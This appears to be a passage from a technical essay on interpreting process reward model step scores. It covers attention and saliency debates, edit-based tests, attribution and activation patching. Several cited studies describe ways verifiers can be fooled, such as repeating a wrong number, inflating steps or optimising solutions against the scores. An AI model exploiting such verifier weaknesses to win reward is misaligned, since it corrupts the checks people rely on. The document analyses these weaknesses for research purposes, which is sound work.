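A step score is the verifier's output, and a plot that prints 0.58 beside step 2 reports that output accurately unless the software distorts it. It is hard to call the plot unfaithful, because it doesn't explain anything until a reader uses the score to say why something happened.

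A plot of step scores is easy to mistake for a heat map that explains a prediction, because both use coloured text. In the heat map, the colour of a word is meant to show how much that word contributed to a single prediction. In the score plot, each step's colour shows a new score for everything up to that point, so the deep red on "The answer is 2" could be entirely due to the sum in step 2.

There is one thing that step scores do explain faithfully, which is the score of the whole solution when software computes it from them. Take the product of the step scores, which was 0.012 for the pens. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, we can work out exactly how much each step contributed to the low result:

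| Step | Score | Share of the total reduction (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 57% |

So if someone asks why this solution lost to a rival, the faithful answer is mainly "because of the score at step 5". That answer is correct by construction, but it points anyone looking for the mistake to the wrong place. It also doesn't explain why step 5 scored 0.08.

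### The dispute over attention

Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights a few years earlier. The networks turned each word of a text into a hidden state, computed weights that summed to 1, and made a prediction from the weighted average of the states. It was natural to colour the words by weight and treat the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. For a given prediction, they could also find very different weights that left it practically unchanged. If a model classifies a review as positive whether the weight is on "brilliant" or on an arbitrary word, the weight on "brilliant" can hardly be the reason for the classification.

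Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parts of the network that compute them and changed them by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the resulting weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that one prediction can have several explanations, since people offer attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

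They then ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On a task of sorting news articles, F1 hardly changed (0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones), so attention did no work there and the task couldn't serve as evidence for either side.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one medical dataset they varied a great deal, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
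- They gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. When it had to detect diabetes from hospital notes, its F1 was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original network's weights.
- They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found by hand. In the simpler model, one such set of weights for the diabetes task gave an F1 of only 0.503.

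They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. The trained weights contained information about which words matter. But different weights can accompany the same predictions, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

Jain and Wallace's central objection doesn't apply to step scores. They changed the attention weights and checked that the output stayed the same, but a step score is the output, so one can't change it and hold the output fixed. The difficulty with PRMs is that one plot is compatible with many causes, as in the thought experiment above, whereas in the attention experiments many heat maps were compatible with the same prediction.

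The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter is more useful here, because its baselines can be adapted to PRMs. One could train the same PRM from several random starting points and see whether the drop at step 2 appears every time. One could also compare a PRM with a baseline that scores steps only by their position or length. If the baseline places the drops about as well as the PRM does, there is little reason to think the PRM is checking the mathematics.

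### Randomising the model

Saliency maps, the equivalent for image classifiers, highlight pixels according to their supposed relevance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

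Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same picture no matter how much of the network was random. Their pictures looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily accept it as the reason for the label "bird".

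*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests, reporting that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed on tasks built so that each image has several objects but only one determines the label. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs.

A PRM would pass the weight test almost automatically. A saliency map comes from a separate procedure applied to a network, and its output may not depend on most of what the network has learned. A PRM outputs its scores directly, so random weights would give meaningless scores. Passing would show only that the scores depend on training, and both the adder and the spotter would pass.

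The label test would be more promising if we shuffled the step labels only among steps in the same position, so that each solution's second step got the label of another solution's second step. This would keep any tendency for late steps to be labelled wrong more often, but break the link between a label and the step's content. If a PRM trained on these labels still produced a similar profile for the pens, the shape of the original profile would depend more on position than on the sum.

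The warning about confirmation bias applies equally here. A reader who has already noticed that 12 + 5 is not 18 will take a drop in the score at step 2 as proof that the verifier detected the error.

### Diagnostic tool or opaque number?

Papers about PRMs describe the scores in different terms. In their survey, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues rate hand-written rules as the most interpretable kind of reward and ORMs as black boxes, with PRMs in between because they offer "precise error localization". Zhang, Shan and colleagues similarly write that their model "precisely identifies" reasoning errors, and they base this claim on two plotted solutions.

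*Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) goes a little further by showing a correct and an incorrect output side by side, with higher-quality steps shaded darker, under the heading "Interpretable Reasoning Process". The step that describes the scene scores 0.59 in the correct output and 0.41 in the incorrect one. But the verifier normalises the two rewards against each other, so they add up to 1. A score of 0.59 therefore means only that this description was rated better than the other, and both could be good or both bad.

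By contrast, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PRM outputs as "opaque scalars with no explanation for why a step receives its score". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) likewise lists the "single opaque scalar output" among the limitations of verifiers that only score. *SymDiag* (2026) criticizes PRMs for not specifying which constraint a step violated.

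The two groups are mostly addressing different questions. The first asks where the error is, and the second asks why the score is low. A PRM can reliably locate errors even if we can't tell why it gives a particular step a low score. However, the first group overstates its case. The survey cites PRM800K as empirical support for precise localisation, but PRM800K is a set of human labels, so it shows only that people can mark faulty steps. Benchmarks test whether PRMs can find those steps, and the results are mixed.

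Xie and colleagues offer a less opaque alternative. Each problem has a rubric that lists good practices, known pitfalls and optional extras. A language model acting as judge decides which items apply and ties each to a step. The pitfalls share a total of −1, so if the pens problem had two of them and the judge found "adds the prices incorrectly" in step 2, that step would lose half a point for a stated reason. The score is the sum of its items, so the breakdown is exact, as it is with the product of step scores.

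This explanation is still only one level deep, because we don't know why the judge decided that the pitfall applied, just as we don't know why a PRM outputs 0.58, although the question is now narrower. The solver also doesn't train on the raw sums. Xie and colleagues subtract the average for the same step across several attempts and divide by the spread, so if every attempt makes the same mistake in step 2, the final reward for that step is 0 in all of them.

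### Four tests for a causal reading

Saying that the wrong sum caused the drop implies predictions about cases other than the one plotted. These predictions can be tested, and at least four kinds of test seem necessary.

The first test is to repair the step. If the error caused the drop, the corrected step, "12 + 5 = 17", should score about as high as other correct steps. With a left-to-right verifier, editing step 2 alone is enough to test its score, but comparing the scores at steps 4 and 5 requires carrying the 17 forward. The spotter also passes this test, so the test needs controls like those in the table, especially a different wrong total.

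Repairing a step is a better test than deleting it. Researchers often test heat maps by erasing the words marked as most important and checking whether the prediction changes. But if we erased step 2 of the pens solution, step 4 would subtract an 18 that no earlier step had introduced, and the gap itself might cause a low score there.

The second test is harmless paraphrase. When a step is reworded, its score should stay low if the error remains and high if the step was correct. Pan and colleagues note that reward scores can vary substantially under minor rewording. If a drop in score disappears when "12 + 5 = 18" becomes "adding the notebook makes 18", the drop was at least partly due to the form of the line. Text has no smallest possible change, so someone has to judge whether a paraphrase is harmless. Writing the total as "eighteen", for example, doesn't change the mathematics but may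 be unusual enough to lower the score by itself.

In the third test, later steps stay consistent with an earlier error. Suppose the solver writes "4 × 3 = 13" in step 1 and then "13 + 5 = 18" in step 2. Step 2 again ends in 18, but the sum is now right. How a good verifier should score step 2 depends on its training labels. Jia and colleagues count everything from the first error onward as wrong. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) likewise trains its PRM with negative labels on the first mistake and all later segments. With such labels, the score should stay low at step 2. If a verifier instead judges each step given the previous lines, its score should rise again.

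The step where the score first falls is therefore a good guide, unlike the level of the score at step 2. Under either kind of label, the score from a verifier that responds to errors should first fall at step 1, while the spotter's would first fall at step 2, where the 18 appears. A related variant keeps "12 + 5 = 18" but follows it with "20 − 17 = 3", which uses the true total but contradicts the line before it. A new drop there would suggest that the verifier is sensitive to contradictions between lines.

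The fourth test is to intervene inside the verifier, because every edit to a text changes several things at once and no set of edits covers everything a verifier might respond to. In activation patching, a researcher runs the verifier on the wrong sum and on the repaired one, copies a single internal value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the score recovers. If one value restores the score and others don't, that value carries whatever caused the drop, but finding out what it represents takes further work.

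Internal tests can also distinguish verifiers that give the same scores on every possible input. For example, one verifier might add digit by digit, while another might have memorised the sums of small numbers. The difference wouldn't matter to most readers of a plot, because "the score fell because the sum is wrong" is true of both, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the verifier checks a sum.

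A verifier won't pass all of these tests every time. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the same of explanations in general. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. For PRMs, such measurements might show that the causal reading holds for most arithmetic slips in school problems but for few missing conditions in olympiad proofs. A reader could then believe "because the sum is wrong" beside the plot for a school problem and doubt a similar sentence beside the plot for an olympiad proof, even if the same verifier scored both.

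## Which features of the text change the scores?

A PRM returns the same scores for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If we edit a solution and a score changes by more than that, the edit must have caused the change, and we can learn this without examining the network's internals. Comparing different solutions doesn't show what caused a difference in scores, because wrong steps can also differ from correct ones in length, wording or position.

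The difficulty is to change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem for reward models that score whole responses to a prompt. They define the effect of a feature, such as a positive tone, as

effect = average of [R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without the feature)],

where R is the score, x the prompt, and y a response that is otherwise the same in both versions. A language model has to write the second version, and it tends to do more than it was asked. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as well, so the measured effect of tone includes the effect of correct spelling.

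The remedy is to have the language model turn a negative review into a positive one and then back into a negative one, and to compare the two rewrites instead of using the original. Neither rewrite has typos, so spelling doesn't affect the comparison. The proof that this works assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these add to the score independently of the feature being tested.

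The first assumption is doubtful for mathematical errors. Changing one digit may be enough to add an error to a correct argument, but removing an error may take an extra sentence. A program that swaps a single number changes nothing else in the text, but it can only produce simple errors.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a plausible reason for a score fails this kind of test. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and suggested features that might explain why one scored higher. The team then added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as predicted for only 35% to 38% of the suggestions, depending on the reward model. If any movement in the right direction counts, random changes in the scores would match both predictions 25% of the time. Some of the failures must come from poor rewrites, and these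 reward models judge general responses instead of mathematical steps. Still, someone who reads a red step and explains its color is making the same kind of guess as GPT-4o.

### Removing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the input of mathematical verifiers. They tested two sizes of Skywork's PRM, plus a PRM and an ORM both built on Llama 3.1. The problems came from five datasets: GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and an English version of China's college entrance exam. For the main experiment, they sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how far each edit moved the score in either direction. They used only the score of the last step. All the distributions they published come from the smallest model, Skywork's 1.5B PRM, on four of the datasets.

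| Edit | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| Remove the question | Smallest change |
| Remove the first half of the steps | Larger change |
| Remove the second half of the steps | Often larger still |
| Remove all steps except the final answer | Largest change among the cuts |
| Swap in another question | Moderate change, especially on GSM8K |
| Change the numbers in the question | Largest change among the edits to the question, especially on GSM8K |

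Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution hangs together and pay little attention to the problem. (The "causality" in their title refers to whether a solution really follows from the problem, not to what causes the score.)

The last two rows of the table count against the second half of that conclusion. The scores changed when the question did, so the verifier does use a question when it has one. Removing the question may matter little because most solutions repeat the relevant parts of it. In the example of the pens and the notebook, a verifier can detect that 12 + 5 is not 18 without the question, but it would need the question to catch a solver who misread the notebook's price as $6 and then added correctly. Xu and colleagues don't report these two kinds of mistake separately, so their result doesn't show whether removing the question makes misreadings harder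 to detect.

Several of the other score changes are ones a good verifier should make. If the question is edited to say that the pens cost $7 each, "4 × 3 = 12" is no longer a correct first step and its score should fall. If the first half of a solution is missing, the remaining steps use numbers that haven't been derived.

Cutting the second half of a solution gives no new score from a left-to-right verifier, because the final score after the cut is already in the middle of the original profile. Cutting the pens solution after step 3 would compare 0.08 with 0.66, and the difference would show only how much the profile changed after step 3.

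Xu and colleagues also used the verifiers to choose among several solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four datasets.

| Verifier | Solutions to choose from | No selection | Full input | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
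| Llama PRM | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama ORM | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The paper describes the loss from removing the question as minor. This is hard to judge for the Skywork models, because selection gains only two or three points even with the question included. The loss is more than minor for the Llama models, where the PRM loses 23% of its gain and the ORM 29%. Giving these two models the wrong question does much more harm than giving them none, and makes their choices worse than no selection at all.

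The contrast in the paper's title is also too sharp. Much of verification is checking consistency, since a step is correct if it fits the question and the lines before it. We should worry about a solution that starts from a misreading of the question and is consistent from then on. The experiments used only the last score, so they don't show whether the score would still first fall at the same step if the question were removed.

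### Paraphrases, wrong questions and false assumptions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B versions of Skywork's PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench solutions edited in eight ways. Four of the edits keep the meaning and should leave the score unchanged, while the other four are meant to lower it. Each solution again got a single score, which was the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step's score for Qwen. These are the average changes.

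| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Paraphrasing changed the score by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions, which makes it less likely that incidental wording caused a large drop in a plot. This isn't conclusive for Qwen, since the lowest score can keep the same value but occur at a different step.

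The results for mismatched questions are hard to reconcile. The paper describes Skywork's score changes as peaking near −0.8 and Qwen's scores as barely changing. But the average changes are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen, which would make Qwen the more sensitive of the two. Skywork's peak and average are compatible only if most of its other scores stayed almost the same, and −0.32 is a large average for scores that barely changed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it would be unwise to conclude that Qwen in particular is insensitive to a wrong question.

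When Tiwari and colleagues added false assumptions, Qwen's score changes fell into two groups, one near −1 and one near 0, so it detected some of the assumptions and missed others. The average change was −0.78. Since scores range from 0 to 1, more than half must have fallen by over 0.5, which implies that Qwen detected most of the assumptions.

Some of the misses may be defensible. In the paper's example, the edited step adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" before continuing the calculation. If no later step uses the assumption, a human marker might cross out the sentence and accept the rest. GPT-4o checked that each assumption was present, but people inspected only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5, so they didn't look at the misses.

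These tests don't show that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", as Tiwari and colleagues conclude. Changing the numbers in the question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, so a pure fluency detector would have given the same score, but Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. The paraphrases don't support the conclusion either, because GPT-4o wrote them and they are presumably about as fluent as the originals.

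Testing whether fluency changes the scores requires varying it separately from correctness. For step 2 in the pens example, one could compare a clumsy but correct version, "12 and the 5 it make 17", with a smooth but wrong one, "Adding the notebook, we obtain a total of 18". A reward model that detected only fluency would give the second version a higher score.

The data do support the weaker claim that PRMs accept some fluent text that contains a logical flaw. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues similarly found that most open PRMs detect fewer than half of the solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues also show that optimising against the scores can produce highly rated solutions that are wrong. This is a good reason not to train a solver on these scores alone, but it is weaker evidence about what affects the scores in ordinary solutions.

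### Extra steps, a new order and confident words

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tried edits that change the structure of a solution without changing whether it is correct. A Llama model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and the team had it put an error into the middle of half of them. After they removed unusable cases, 4,687 solutions remained. They scored these with five PRMs before and after three kinds of edit:

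- Step inflation adds steps that only restate earlier ones, such as "Let me restate what we have so far".
- Reordering moves steps that don't depend on each other.
- Confidence markers are phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" at the start of each step.

The inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. A solution's score here is the average of its step scores.

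| PRM | Step inflation | Reordering | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

The figure of 47.6% for Qwen looks alarming, but it may be largely a matter of averaging. Shihab and colleagues themselves prove that if a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and one inserts m steps with an average score of q, the solution's score changes by

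m/(k + m) × (q − r).

The step scores for the pens solution average 0.54. Adding two true restatements with scores of 0.9 would raise the average to 0.64, an increase of 19%, even if every original step kept its score. The solution would then count as inflated, even though true restatements should get high scores and a plot would still show the drop at the wrong sum. If the team had used the lowest step score instead, as Tiwari and colleagues did for Qwen, inserted steps could have raised a solution's score only by changing the scores of the original steps.

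The 10% threshold also makes the rate hard to interpret. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, but no rise from a score above 0.91 can count, because scores cannot exceed 1. The rate also ignores decreases in score. Step inflation raised 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores by more than 10%, but lowered its average score by 0.027.

Reordering is better evidence about the PRMs, because the steps stay the same and their average can change only if the PRM scores at least one of them differently in its new place. For Math-Shepherd, the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness fell from 0.381 to 0.229. Shihab and colleagues explain this as noise. If reordering adds random changes that have nothing to do with correctness, the correlation shrinks by the factor

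σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²),

where σ_S² is the variance of the original scores and σ_η² that of the noise. To explain the fall for Math-Shepherd, the noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores. However, according to their own plot of the distributions, the scores of wrong solutions rose while those of correct solutions stayed roughly where they were. Such a change does depend on correctness, so it looks more as if reordering made errors harder for Math-Shepherd to detect.

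Reordering may also have made some solutions worse. Annotators checked a sample and judged 11.3% of its reordered solutions invalid, for example because a step came before something it relied on. The team removed the invalid solutions it found but didn't have people check the whole set.

Other evidence also suggests that the position of a step matters. Song and colleagues found on PRMBench that PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, recognised faulty steps better the later they came, while commercial language models did about equally well at all positions. A PRM that tends to give late steps lower scores would show the same pattern. Math-Shepherd could well do this, because its Monte Carlo labels usually turn negative partway through a wrong solution. But late errors may also be easier to recognise, and PRMBench doesn't test the same error in different places. The reordering experiment does move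 the same steps around, so it makes an effect of position more credible.

Confidence markers lowered the correlation between step scores and correctness by at most 0.02 for any of the five PRMs. Like the paraphrasing results, this suggests that word choice within a step influences these PRMs less than many people suspect.

### Changing one step

All of these experiments reduce each solution's profile to one number. Testing whether a wrong step caused the score drop next to it requires the complete profiles of two solutions that differ in that step.

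When an error lowers a step's score, the drop from the previous step in a single plot isn't an exact measure of the error's effect. Suppose the correct pens solution scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, and the faulty one scored 0.97, 0.58, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.08. The faulty solution's score falls by 0.39 from step 1 to step 2, but the correct solution's score also falls by 0.04, so the error accounts for only 0.35 of the drop.

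Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built pairs of solutions that would suit such an experiment:

1. They start from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows, has verified.
2. They corrupt one step in the middle. A rule might allow exactly one of two statements to be true, for example, and the corrupted step treats them as both true or both false.
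3. The prover recomputes the later steps as if the corrupted step were right.
4. They check that the corrupted step is really invalid. For most error types, this means that it doesn't follow from the steps before it.
5. They translate both chains into ordinary prose with the same names and background story.

One of their examples is about a baker. In the correct version, a step establishes that he makes pastries shaped like animals, and the next step uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The faulty version omits the step about the pastries and states the same conclusion in identical words, without support. A verifier that used only the wording of the conclusion could not distinguish the two versions.

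If the two solutions have identical wording before the changed step, a left-to-right PRM must give them the same scores up to that point. The first difference between their score profiles shows the immediate effect of the error, and later differences show how long the effect lasts. But the later steps also differ in content, because the prover has recomputed them, so a large gap at the end may not come directly from the original error.

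Chi and Wang, who did not publish such profiles, used 20,000 pairs as training data and labelled the corrupted step and everything after it as wrong. The resulting PRMs were better at choosing from eight solutions to logic problems, raising average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. The Llama PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still poor.

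Chi and Wang also asked general language models to judge 100 of their synthetic solutions. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the solutions. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5%. Chi and Wang take the gap as a sign that finding the first error requires more than classifying steps. But the gap may arise only because misjudgements add up from step to step, as false alarms do. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right on 86.6% of steps has a 56% chance of being right four times in a row.

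In an experiment in *EDIT* (2026), language models mark written answers in subjects such as biology and history. When a model arrives at the wrong mark, the method picks the step in its reasoning that seems responsible, rewrites it, and lets the model continue four times. On the biology answers, at least one continuation reached the correct mark in 33.5% of cases, compared with 30.0% for a control that rewrote a random step from a similar position. On the history answers, the figures were 22.0% and 16.6%.

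So most of the success came from rewriting some step at about that point, not from rewriting the suspicious one. A PRM's score could also recover for this reason. If it recovers after we repair the wrong sum, we should also check how much it recovers when we rewrite a correct step nearby. *EDIT* measures final marks, not step scores, so it doesn't show whether this happens with PRMs.

The largest-drop test by Fanconi and colleagues seems to be the closest published test of a whole profile. But they looked for the drop only in the altered solution, so in any single case the score might already have fallen at the same place in the original solution.

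## What happens inside the verifier when it scores a step?

Edits to a solution can't show how a verifier computes its scores. For that, one has to look inside the network, and the easiest place to start is its last operation. In many PRMs this is a linear score head:

score = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the final hidden state at the end of the step, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the products and b together. The function σ then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, as before. A head with two outputs is equivalent, because the score depends only on the difference between them. The two-layer head that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used doesn't have this form, so what follows only partly applies to it.

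The hidden state is itself a sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

The term e represents the token itself. Each of the L layers then adds two lists of numbers. One comes from its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads working side by side, so its output splits further into one list per head. Multiplying everything by w gives each component a share of the total:

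w·h = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a_L + w·m_L.

This accounting is exact. (Most networks rescale h just before the head, but that multiplies all the shares by the same factor.) It doesn't reveal what caused each share, as an invented example shows. In the problem of the pens and the notebook, suppose that step 2 scores 0.58 with the wrong sum, 12 + 5 = 18, and 0.93 with the right one. The components might add up like this, in log-odds:

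| Component | Wrong sum | Right sum |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head in layer 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The MLP in the last layer | −2.20 | 0.07 |
| Everything else, including b | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Total | 0.32 | 2.59 |
| Score | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The last MLP accounts for the entire drop in the table, but the head in layer 12 could still be what detects the error. The head could add a signal to the hidden state in a direction that w ignores, so its own share would be 0, and the last MLP would convert that signal into a lower score. Without the head there would then be no drop. The table would also look the same if the head responded to the number 18 instead of the wrong sum.

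The shares are also incomplete because they cover only the token where the PRM computes the score, often the marker after the step. The network may do most of the checking at earlier tokens, such as the digits in "12 + 5 = 18". The shares include that work only as part of what attention carries to the scoring token.

### Comparing shares with interventions

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that does this accounting for reward models and can also intervene on them. Nadaf tried it on two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Both models score whole responses to general requests, not steps.

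One of the library's tools applies the score head to the hidden state after every layer, as if the network ended there. For Skywork, the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. For ArmoRM, this happened 64% to 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of response. The tool detects a verdict only once it lies along w, so Skywork's late gap doesn't show that the verdict forms late. In the invented example, the verdict exists from layer 12 onwards but the tool doesn't detect it until the end.

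The accounting itself gave a uniform picture. In the three categories that Nadaf lists for each model (helpfulness, correctness and safety), the last MLP was among the ten largest shares for at least 192 of 200 pairs. He then tested whether large shares mean large effects. He replaced each component's output for the better response with its output for the worse one, and measured how much the score changed. Each model has 64 such components, an attention part and an MLP in each of 32 layers. These are the rank correlations between the size of a component's share and the size of its effect:

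| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

If shares predicted effects well, these figures would be close to 1. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention part (6.09) had the largest effects.

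Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, meaning that later parts of the network can compensate for a missing component. Redundancy can't explain why swapping the last MLP had almost no effect, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. If 5.60 was the MLP's contribution to the score of one response, its contribution to the other may have been about the same, so swapping them would have little effect. If 5.60 was the difference between its contributions to the two responses, the swap should have changed the score by roughly that much.

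The effect of 30.31 for the first MLP is also suspicious. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 on average, so replacing one whole response with the other would usually change the score by far less. The swap probably put the network into a state that no real text produces. Nadaf acknowledges that a single pair per category gives little idea of how large the mismatch usually is. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a component's share as its causal effect.

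He also added directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity to Skywork's hidden state in varying amounts, and the score rose linearly. He takes this apparently causal result as a strong sign that the network represents agreement as a direction. But it may follow from the formula for the head, since adding any direction just before a linear head changes the score linearly. The slopes for all six concepts are about 2.9 times their alignment with w, as expected if he added them there.

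The library can score single steps, but Nadaf lists step-level attribution for PRMs as a known gap.

### Activation patching in three runs

Nadaf's swaps are a form of activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It usually takes three runs:

1. Run the network on one text and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a second text, which differs from the first in a controlled way, and record the output.
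3. Run it on the second text again, but replace one internal value with the saved one and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

If the third run's output moves towards the output for the first text, the replaced value influences the output. Replacing a value with zero is simpler but may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from another run, citing the argument that zeros and averages take the network too far from states it could really be in.

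Even then, patching can give misleading results. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the saved value may be incompatible with the text it is inserted into, several circuits may do the same job, or the signal may be spread over many values. A failed patch therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. The book recommends also removing components, testing on new kinds of prompts, and patching unrelated values as a control.

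### How small language models check a sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant patching study. It tests four small language models, prompted to judge arithmetic, on word problems that involve adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem comes with a worked solution, and the model has to continue the text with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In one example, the correct sum is 5 + 8 = 13. One faulty solution gives the sum as 16, and another gives the correct sum but then concludes that Jane has 16 apples.

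The team wrote eight templates with different wording and, for each kind of error, generated 6,000 pairs of prompts from each template. The two prompts in a pair are the same except that one contains the error. For each template, the team used 5,000 pairs to find the components that matter and 1,000 to decide how many of them to keep.

Patching every connection between components separately would have taken too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used an approximation. For each internal value, it multiplies the difference between the two runs by the slope of the output with respect to that value:

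estimated effect ≈ (value in run 1 − value in run 2) × slope.

This takes only two ordinary runs, plus one backward pass to get all the slopes. It works well only when the output changes roughly in proportion to the value.

They then added connections, or edges, to the circuit in order of estimated effect, largest first, until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the difference between the model's outputs for "valid" and "invalid". This took 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. The search started at 100, so smaller circuits might have been enough for some templates. The paper calls this match faithfulness, but the term is narrower here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It means that the circuit reproduces the average output on these prompts, though it may still lack parts the model uses.

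Most of the edges lie in the middle layers, at the token for the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call some of the attention heads there consistency heads. In one of the Qwen models, head 2 of layer 12 gives a high attention weight from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match. If the solution has 16 as the sum and 13 as the answer, the weight is high for the first digits and low for the second. These heads compare the two numbers as written, without computing 5 + 8.

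This suggests that writing the same wrong number twice could fool the models. If the solution has 5 + 8 = 16 and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples, all the digits match. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one, where guessing would get 25%.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
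| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The model that was best at detecting a wrong number when it appeared once was the worst when the same wrong number appeared twice. Its nearly perfect detection in the first case came mostly from checking whether two numbers agreed, rather than from checking the sum.

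To test whether the consistency heads cause this, the team ran the models on solutions that contain the same wrong number twice. They replaced the attention weights of two to six of these heads with weights from solutions where only the sum was wrong. Accuracy rose substantially in all four models. As a control, the team also patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

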